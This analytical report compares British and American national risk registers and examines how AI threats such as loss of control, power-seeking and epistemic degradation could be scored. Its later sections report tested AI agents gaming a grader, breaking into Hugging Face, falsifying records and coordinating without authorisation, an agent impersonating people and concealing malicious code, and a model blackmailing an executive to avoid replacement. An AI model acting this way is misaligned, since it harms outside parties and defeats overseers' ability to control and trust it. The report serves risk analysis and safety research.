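The Trump administration took up the idea of a register in March 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave officials 240 days, until mid-November, to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register. Under the order, the register should quantify risks to guide federal budgets, intelligence work and investment by states and companies. Officials must review it at least every four years, whereas Congress ordered an assessment every ten years.

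It is narrower in scope than the British register because it covers only "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would clearly qualify. An AI system that damaged the grid through a fault in its training would be harder to classify, since the cause is neither natural nor, in the usual sense, malign. The 2022 Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering accidental threats.

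Threats to public knowledge may also fall outside the register. The order directed officials to review policies on critical infrastructure but excluded any that concern misinformation, disinformation or "cognitive infrastructure", which it left to a separate process. The exclusion doesn't formally apply to the register, but officials who follow the order's idea of infrastructure would have little reason to include a decline in people's ability to tell what is true.

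The register was still unfinished in June 2026, when the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) described it as not yet implemented. The strategy, which came out about a year after its deadline, calls for officials to base their estimates on realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". British officials also exclude highly unlikely extremes, but they have published rules for doing so, while the strategy doesn't explain how to tell a speculative scenario from a realistic one. If US officials accepted the RAND researchers' view that AI takeover is a thought exercise, they could leave it out of the register as speculative.

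The strategy describes AI only as an asset, not as a source of risk. In the foreword, President Trump celebrates the faster construction of AI infrastructure, and the main text recommends trustworthy American AI as a way to make the country more resilient.

The strategy also rejects planning for all hazards together, an approach the White House says has "reached the limit of its utility". Under the strategy, money should go where it reduces risk most. This approach depends more on accurate risk estimates than the British practice of planning for common consequences does, and such estimates are hard to make for a danger as poorly understood as AI.

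The US government has addressed AI risks more directly outside the register. According to the National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*, a June 2026 executive order set out a process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also provides for classified tests of the models' capabilities, but says that developers don't need a permit. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September.

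In October, the White House set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton. *У Белого дома появился ИИ-куратор* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news article, says the task force has 120 days to produce its main report, which will bring a wide range of technological threats into one investigation. The task force could therefore come closer to a risk assessment for AI than the strategy did. Its membership may be a weakness. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's infrastructure, has no visible part in the project.

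### The five threats by document

None of the public British and American documents compared here names all five threats as dangers from AI. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers four and omits power-seeking AI. The RAND study also covers four, including power-seeking AI, though it is skeptical of that threat. The remark about fascist institutions comes close to the fifth, concentration of power, but the AI chapter doesn't explain how AI could help a few people or companies gather power and escape the usual checks.

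The table covers only Britain and the United States. The assessments of other governments, including the Netherlands, Canada and Ireland, were not checked, so another country may have named all five threats. "Named" means that the document mentions the threat in connection with AI but doesn't score it.

| Document | Power-seeking AI | Epistemic degradation | Concentration of power | AI-enabled pathogen design | Great-power arms race |
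|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis (2025) | absent | named | named | named | named |
| UK AI Risk Register (unpublished) | reportedly scored, as loss of control | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| RAND study for DHS (2024) | named | named | absent | named | named |
| US National Resilience Strategy (2026) | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |

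## Where AI strains the scoring method

Neither the British nor the American government has published a score for an AI threat. To produce one by the British method, officials would have to choose a scenario and a time window, then estimate how likely the scenario is within that window and how much harm it would do. Each step is harder for AI than for a flood. In 2025 an Australian charity asked 64 experts to try something similar, then compared the results with the British scores for pandemics in a way that is easy to misread.

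### Choosing a scenario

An entry has to describe one event, but loss of control could mean many different events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, covers cases ranging from an AI system rapidly copying itself out of its developer's computers to people gradually losing their influence. Officials could write an acute scenario for the escape. The gradual loss has no date on which an emergency begins, so under British rules it would probably remain a chronic risk without a score.

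A risk's cause also affects its entry in the register. The House of Lords Library points out that someone might deliberately build an AI system to be hard to control, either to do harm or to protect it from interference. A system could also undermine human control because its developers specified its objectives badly. Even if the damage were identical, British officials would use a two-year window for the deliberate version, as a malicious risk, and a five-year window for the accidental one.

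Officials would also have to decide how severe a scenario to score. The reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely extremes, and for floods officials can judge what counts as extreme from past floods. Nobody has set that limit for AI. A runaway system disabling hospital computers for a week would probably qualify as a reasonable worst case, while one killing everyone probably would not. If officials scored the hospital scenario, readers would learn nothing about the deadlier one from the score.

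A badly chosen scenario can mislead planners even about a familiar danger. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, which would score 3 for impact. By the time he spoke, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people. Scientists had studied two earlier deadly coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, so whoever made that estimate had more evidence than the writer of an AI scenario would have.

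### Setting the window

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in the register's five-year window and a 45% chance over thirty years.

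The formula works only if *p* stays constant. That is a reasonable assumption for a volcano but hard to defend for AI, because the systems keep changing and more people use them each year. For example, a hypothetical danger might have a 0.1% chance of occurring in the first year. If the chance stays the same, the five-year total is 0.5%, which scores 2 for likelihood. If it doubles every year, the total is 3.1%, which scores 3, and most of the risk comes in the last two years. The chance could also fall if safety measures improve faster than the systems do.

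Dangers expected after the assessment window don't affect the score. An official who expected AI to be harmless until 2032 and extremely dangerous afterwards would have to give it the lowest likelihood score in 2026.

More frequent reviews would help scores keep up with rapid change. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, engineers who reviewed the 2019 British method for the Cabinet Office recommend basing how often each risk is reassessed on how sensitive it is to changes in technology and society. At the time, the government used a fixed two-year cycle.

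### Estimating the likelihood

Officials have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they could look at smaller incidents, but nobody knows how to turn the rate of such incidents into the probability of a disaster. For example, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs in July 2026 and identified no real-world harm from them.

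That leaves expert opinion, which varies widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that include 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". As listed, the estimates also lack a time frame and a common definition of the event, so officials couldn't place them in a likelihood band even if they trusted them.

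Data on rare disasters is normally scarce. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on estimating sea-level rise, notes that risk analysts have used experts' judgements for over 50 years for this reason. In the more careful methods, analysts test the accuracy of each expert's probabilities and give more weight to the more accurate experts. Officials could do the same for AI, although an expert who is good at predicting next year's AI capabilities may be no better than anyone else at predicting a disaster.

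There is no agreed alternative. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and found that every method had drawbacks and none was best for all purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority in July 2026.

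The British scale allows for rough estimates, because officials only have to pick a wide band. But if experts can't agree whether a scenario's likelihood is under 0.2% or over 25%, officials could put it in any column of the grid.

### Scoring the impact

The top impact score covers any death toll above 1,000, with no upper limit. In a hypothetical example, a country of 68 million people faces a 0.1% chance, over five years, of an AI disaster that kills everyone in it. The expected death toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, or 0.001 × 68,000,000 = 68,000. This is an average over many imagined runs of the same five years, and in nearly all of them no such disaster happens.

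The table compares this with an invented industrial disaster and with the pandemic in the 2026 register. The pandemic's death toll is the rough figure calculated earlier from ratios in an older edition.

| Event | Chance over five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disaster (invented) | 0.1% | 68 million | 68,000 | 1 | 5 |
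| Industrial disaster (invented) | 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 4 | 5 |
| Pandemic | 5–25% | about 860,000 | 43,000–215,000 | 4 | 5 |

On the grid, the industrial disaster is in the same square as the pandemic and looks much more urgent than the AI disaster. But the AI disaster's expected toll is more than 200 times the industrial disaster's and falls within the pandemic's range.

The expected toll depends on the probability assigned to the AI disaster. If that probability were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected toll would fall from 68,000 to 680, and the disaster would no longer meet the threshold for the register. Nobody can tell from current evidence which probability is closer to the truth.

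### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for stricter AI laws, published its Australian AI Legislation Stress Test in August 2025. In a submission to a New South Wales inquiry, Good Ancestors Policy (2023) described itself as dedicated to reducing existential risk. The press release for the stress test, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), presents the results as a case for an Australian AI Act. The charity's aims are a reason to check how it interpreted the survey answers, though they don't invalidate the survey.

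Lead author Greg Sadler and his colleagues surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. The experts estimated how likely each of five threats was to cause harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm could be. The severity levels had the same death thresholds as the British register, with costs in Australian dollars.

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, gives the results for each threat. In the table, "harm likely" is the share of experts who saw at least a 55% chance of harm above a minimum level. "High impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

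| Threat | Meaning | Harm likely | High impact if it occurs | Catastrophic if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | an AI agent pursues the right goal badly, for example by inventing results | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | an agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | people remove the safeguards from a model anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 17% |
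| Access to dangerous capabilities | AI helps people acquire skills such as making biological or cyber weapons | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | 18% | 74% | 54% |

Loss of control ranked last for likelihood, but more experts called it potentially catastrophic than any other threat for which the charity gives a figure. The share of experts who considered current government measures inadequate ranged from 78% to 93% across the threats and was highest for loss of control.

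*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports an overall likelihood within five years of 10–20% for loss of control and 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities. The experts made dangerous capabilities their top priority and expected the harm to reach 201–1,000 deaths, or A$2–20 billion in damage, each year. A yearly total can include many small incidents, whereas an acute entry in the British register describes one event.

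The authors also used a five-year window for every threat, including deliberate misuse, which British officials would assess over two years. If the annual risk is constant, a 40–50% chance over five years equals about 18–24% over two. That would lower the likelihood score for dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4, even though the underlying risk estimate is the same. If the risk is rising, the two-year figure would be lower still.

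The Australian government has since acted on only some of what the charity wanted. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reported that the National AI Plan left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that ministers had earlier proposed. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the government was preparing to launch an AI Safety Institute.

### The comparison with pandemics

Australia has no national risk assessment, so the paper used the British one as a benchmark. It concluded that losing control of AI is "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". This looks right on the British grid, where a likelihood of 10–20% scores 4 and a catastrophic impact scores 5, the same scores as the pandemic.

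The 10–20% is the chance that loss of control causes more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in costs, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. Good Ancestors calls this "moderate" harm, but the same number of deaths scores only 2, or "limited", in the British register. An incident could pass the low cost threshold without injuring anyone. Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost more than ten times that amount in a day. The British figure for pandemics, by contrast, is the likelihood of a specific scenario with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

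The chance of a catastrophic loss of control is probably below 10–20%, since some harmful incidents would cause fewer than 1,000 deaths. If half of the incidents above the minimum became catastrophic, the chance would be 5–10%, which still scores 4. If one in ten did, it would be 1–2%, which scores 3. The survey results don't show which fraction is more realistic. In the survey, 54% of the experts rated the potential harm as catastrophic, but that is a share of experts, not of incidents. Some may also have taken "potential" to mean the worst plausible outcome, and others the most likely one.

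The two dangers could differ hugely in size even with identical scores. Some other surveys also set a far higher threshold for "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, defines it as more than 1 million deaths. The Australian results are good evidence that these experts took loss of control seriously, but their answers don't fully support the comparison with pandemics.

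### Should registers include global catastrophes?

Boyd and Wilson (2023, *Risk Analysis*) argue that governments leave almost all of the largest risks out of their national risk assessments. They examined five assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic risks. Norwegian officials gave one sentence to the possibility that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, and did not discuss the global consequences. By Boyd and Wilson's estimates, several existential risks each have a higher expected annual toll than all the usual natural hazards combined. They say that several of these risks still have a higher toll than other commonly listed risks even if it includes only people alive today and covers only one year.

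Boyd and Wilson also tested how much a ranking depends on its assumptions. They ranked six invented risks by expected deaths, then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or fifty), the discount rate (how much less a future death counts than a present one), and the decision rule. The order changed in seven of eight analyses. On a standard grid, two of the risks sat close together near the high-priority corner, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other. They want governments to agree on the assumptions in public, then rank risks by their expected consequences.

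Boyd and Wilson answer the objection that the probabilities of such catastrophes are guesses by pointing out that governments already use very unstable estimates. They cite the researcher Kevin Kohler, who found that Swiss officials put the chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 per year in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. On the British scale, which uses five-year probabilities, the chance would fall from about 6% to 0.3%, and the score from 4 to 2. However, the Swiss revised their figure after a new mathematical analysis, and scientists can look for traces of past storms in tree rings, but they have no comparable record for checking an estimate for AI.

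The European Commission offers an alternative to Britain's limits on which risks to include, and a global AI catastrophe would qualify under it. According to Boyd and Wilson, the Commission recommends assessing any risk likely to cost more than 0.6% of gross national income, however rare it is, and ideally looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

The reply to this critique is that registers serve emergency planners. The UK government plans for every risk in the assessment through a lead department, so each new entry adds to a department's work. A hospital manager can prepare for a thousand burns patients but not for a disaster that nobody survives. Planners need plausible scenarios they can act on. They also need to compare those scenarios, and in its 2022 response to a House of Lords committee, the UK government defended using a single, consistent method for the most serious risks.

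This is a good argument against an entry for human extinction, but a much weaker one against entries for smaller AI disasters. If an AI disaster killed 1% of the population, hospitals and councils would have a lot of work to do, and they already plan for a pandemic with a similar toll. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends considering several scenarios for each risk and basing decisions on impact and preparedness, "with less focus on likelihood". Officials could follow that advice by writing AI scenarios of different sizes without first settling how likely each one is.

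The Lords committee took a third position in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Parliament, 2021). It noted that extreme risks can include slow, chronic changes as well as sudden shocks. According to PreventionWeb, the report calls for a shift from forecasting individual risks to general preparedness. That would make AI's ranking less important, but it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing an unsafe system, and prevention is the only useful policy for a disaster with no survivors.

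Whether such a disaster belongs in a register therefore depends on what the government uses the register for. The White House wants its register to guide federal budgets, so leaving out the largest risks would matter more there than in the British register.

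## AI systems that seek power

RAND's researchers called an AI takeover a thought exercise, and British officials have apparently assessed loss of control only in the unpublished AI Risk Register. Until recently, the case for worrying about loss of control rested mainly on argument. AI agents are systems that work through many-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents being tested in two separate places targeted real organisations to complete their tasks. The agents went far beyond their authority, and in the larger incident they gathered access and helpers, but people were still able to stop them in both cases.

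### How people could lose control

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could become a catastrophic threat. A sudden loss of control would take roughly four steps.

The risk starts with a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that they can measure this behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the system's objectives. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it looked successful, instead of learning to grab the ball. A far more capable system could have the same flaw and still pass its tests, because a system that aims for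 a high score can behave just like one that aims to do good work until a shortcut is available.

An AI system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. It can't finish its task after someone switches it off, and extra money, computing power or access gives it more ways to succeed. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Most dangers in a risk register are passive in this way, apart from deliberate attacks.

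Oversight also has to fail before a power-seeking AI system can cause a catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Competition also makes oversight harder, because cautious developers fall behind reckless ones if safer systems cost more or do less.

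Finally, the system gains influence that people can't take back. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Another might control weapons so powerful that fighting it would be ruinous. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after its release, as long as openly seeking power seemed too risky.

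### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned this story into an argument with six premises and gave each a probability. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

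Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that the whole sequence occurs by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
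| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On the difficulty of building safe systems, Carlsmith expected that removing every tendency to seek power would be very hard. But a system might need to behave safely only in the situations it meets, and training it strongly against visible misbehaviour might largely achieve that. Companies would also have reasons not to release a system they distrusted, such as regulation and liability.

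He had some doubt about the fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the defeat of humanity. People might well regain control after that much damage, although he thought the situation would look dire by then.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't specify which premises he had changed his mind about. He had always treated the original figure as imprecise, and trying low and high values for each premise gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

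Multiplying many probabilities can make the result too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to shrink the estimate. They can also easily forget that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and added that a catastrophe could occur even if some premises were false. He would have raised his estimate by a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

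He also gave reasons to suspect that the figure was too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

A 5% chance spread evenly from 2021 to 2070 is about 0.5% in any five years, which would roughly correspond to a likelihood score of 2 in the British register. A 10% chance from 2022 would be about 1.1% and score 3. But the risk wouldn't be spread evenly, because the systems have to exist first. Someone who now considered the first premise certain, but kept Carlsmith's other original numbers, would get a total of about 8%. The Australian experts' estimate is much higher, at 10–20% over five years, but it covers far smaller incidents.

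### What the theorems prove

Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power helps with most goals. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model the world as a set of situations, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each situation a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time.

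Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Leaving out some adjustments for scale and for the reward in the starting situation, the definition is:

power(*s*) = average over *R* of *V*(*s*, *R*)

Here *s* is the situation, *R* is a reward function, and *V* is the most reward an agent can earn from *s* under *R*. A situation with many routes out has high power because the agent has a better chance of reaching whatever earns reward under *R*.

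A small example shows how this leads to a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can choose among three other final outcomes. If the four outcomes are ranked randomly by reward, the best one is on the right three times out of four. With *n* outcomes on the right, the fraction is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 outcomes would make it 99%. The agent goes right because the best outcome is probably there, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

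Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. In environments with suitable symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of the ways to assign the same rewards to different situations, not the probability that real training will produce an agent that behaves this way. The result also applies only to optimal agents, which real AI systems are not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, relaxes that condition to cover any decision-maker that someone could redirect towards a wide enough range of outcomes by changing its settings.

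The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One difficulty is that keeping options open doesn't necessarily mean taking power from people. A chess program gains options by keeping its pieces mobile, but nobody outside the game loses anything. Predicting a catastrophe from the theorems would also require showing that a real system's best options include overpowering people, and that its training would lead it to do so.

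The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected almost any intelligent agent to share certain aims, including acquiring resources and improving itself. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow tests this idea by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and choose actions that give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Gallow concludes that rationality alone gives, at best, weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

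These objections refute the claim that mathematics makes dangerous AI likely, but they don't show that dangerous AI is unlikely, since nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Companies train agents to finish long, difficult tasks, and passwords, computing power and cooperation often help with such tasks. Companies can also train agents to respect limits. Which effect is stronger depends on the training, so the best evidence is how trained systems behave.

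### Evidence before July 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reached a compatible conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models for the report.

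METR assessed whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it robust enough to survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the following months. It says that the pilot wasn't designed for robust accountability, since the companies could withdraw without any announcement and could remove private information from the results.

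METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an ongoing catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. It includes only known cases, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

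Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in artificial office scenarios. In one test, the model could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The result shows that a model can act to keep its position, but gives little indication of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

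### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

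OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cyber security exercises. Each agent had to break into a test program using one particular flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an improvised message board. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

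Within hours, agents found a way to produce the answers without solving the exercises. However, they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated grader would check their methods and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly looking for information on how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

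The transcripts show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that were active on the message board and had been there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

They also cooperated in ways that OpenAI had not authorised. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of time to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but help the group. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which may partly explain the cooperation, but METR did not investigate whether it does.

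About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests. When agents explained their interest in altering records, they said they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. A method that fooled the grader might still have misled a human investigator.

The attack began to fade early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

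OpenAI had already had some warning in late June, when an agent gained administrator access to an internal system that agents were using to exchange messages. The company investigated, and on 6 July it replaced the system and erased the messages. Agents in the new tests were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July, a period METR wasn't asked to examine.

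METR's account has limits that matter for the argument about power. OpenAI and METR agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour. The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

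### The British test runs

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cyber security challenge in a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure the most the models could do. These conditions differ from those of public use.

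Agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

These figures don't give a reliable rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs were not independent.

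In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The task explains some of this behaviour. In several runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, and AISI had not told it to avoid deceiving people. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way despite having everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it took a stranger for part of a simulation, it made a dangerous mistake but did not knowingly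 deceive a real person.

### What the incidents support

These events can be interpreted in three ways that are easy to confuse. The agents may have exceeded their authority to finish a task. They may have sought power as a means, collecting access and resources that would be useful for whatever they did next. Or there may have been a lasting loss of human control.

The evidence that agents exceeded their authority is strong, and in the Hugging Face attack it includes their own written reasoning. Impossible exercises gave the agents a reason to look for shortcuts but did not authorise them to attack another company. The flawed exercises are not a very reassuring explanation, because people often give AI agents badly designed tasks.

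Some evidence, mostly from the Hugging Face attack, suggests that agents sought power as a means to an end. In that attack, agents gained access to systems, built shared tools and recruited others. Much of this work was meant to help with any exercise, not just their own, which fits the broad definition of power-seeking.

This behavior fits the theory less closely. The theory suggests that an agent would protect its own ability to continue, yet some of these agents gave up their own chances for the group. That could still make sense if copies of a model with similar tasks act as a team. But METR described the agents as trying to get a passing score on a test, not to hold power afterward. Before the attack, METR said it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power, and its August account doesn't report a clear example of one.

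Neither incident was a lasting loss of control. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and OpenAI deactivated the research model. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity had been going on for three days. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

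The incidents support Carlsmith's argument by making it harder to doubt that capable systems will pursue unintended goals and that their overseers will sometimes miss it. They are much weaker evidence that such behaviour could grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. They also show a weakness in how he set up the argument. His third and fourth premises are about systems that someone has chosen to deploy, while these agents did their damage during testing. A company can't avoid that risk by withholding models it distrusts, because it has to run a model to find out whether to trust it.

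RAND's researchers did not have this evidence in 2024. The early part of a pathway to catastrophe is no longer only hypothetical, though nobody has observed the last part.

Carlsmith doubted that the worst would happen partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people time to respond. One of the investigators, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last. Whether a warning helps depends on how governments and companies respond. In February 2026, before either incident, an MP asked how the British government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan replied by describing research, including a project with up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but he did not name a mechanism for coordinating a response.

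## Damage to a society's ability to know and decide

A warning such as the Hugging Face attack helps only if officials and voters can find out what happened and agree on what to do about it. Epistemic degradation is a decline in that ability. AI could contribute by making fabricated content easy to produce, persuading people in conversation, misleading people who rely on it, and giving people a reason to doubt genuine evidence. In experiments from 2026, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The damage this persuasion could do outside experiments depends largely on how many people it reaches and how long the effect lasts.

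A single false story is a much smaller problem than damage to a society's ability to correct false stories. Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's tap water is poisoned. If the water company tests the supply and most people believe the result, the town loses little more than the money spent on bottled water. If people no longer believe the company, they may also ignore its next warning to boil their water. A healthy society still makes mistakes, but it has journalists, judges, scientists and officials who can correct them in time, and enough people accept the corrections.

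Epistemic degradation would cause much of its harm by making other emergencies worse. The pandemic scenario in the British register would kill roughly 860,000 people, on the estimate given earlier. If distrust of health advice raised that toll by 1%, another 8,600 people would die, more than eight times the number needed for the top impact score. Nobody could tell afterwards which deaths distrust had caused, so officials would probably attribute all of them to the virus.

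### Cheap fabrication

With AI, one person can quickly produce convincing text, pictures and voices. The obvious fear is that false content will swamp everything else.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation, argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown. They reasoned that the internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it, and those who want it can easily find it. Demand and attention therefore limit misinformation more than supply does, so a larger supply should change little. In 2024, ahead of that year's elections, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights judged that the leading technological threat was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, not the creation of content with AI.

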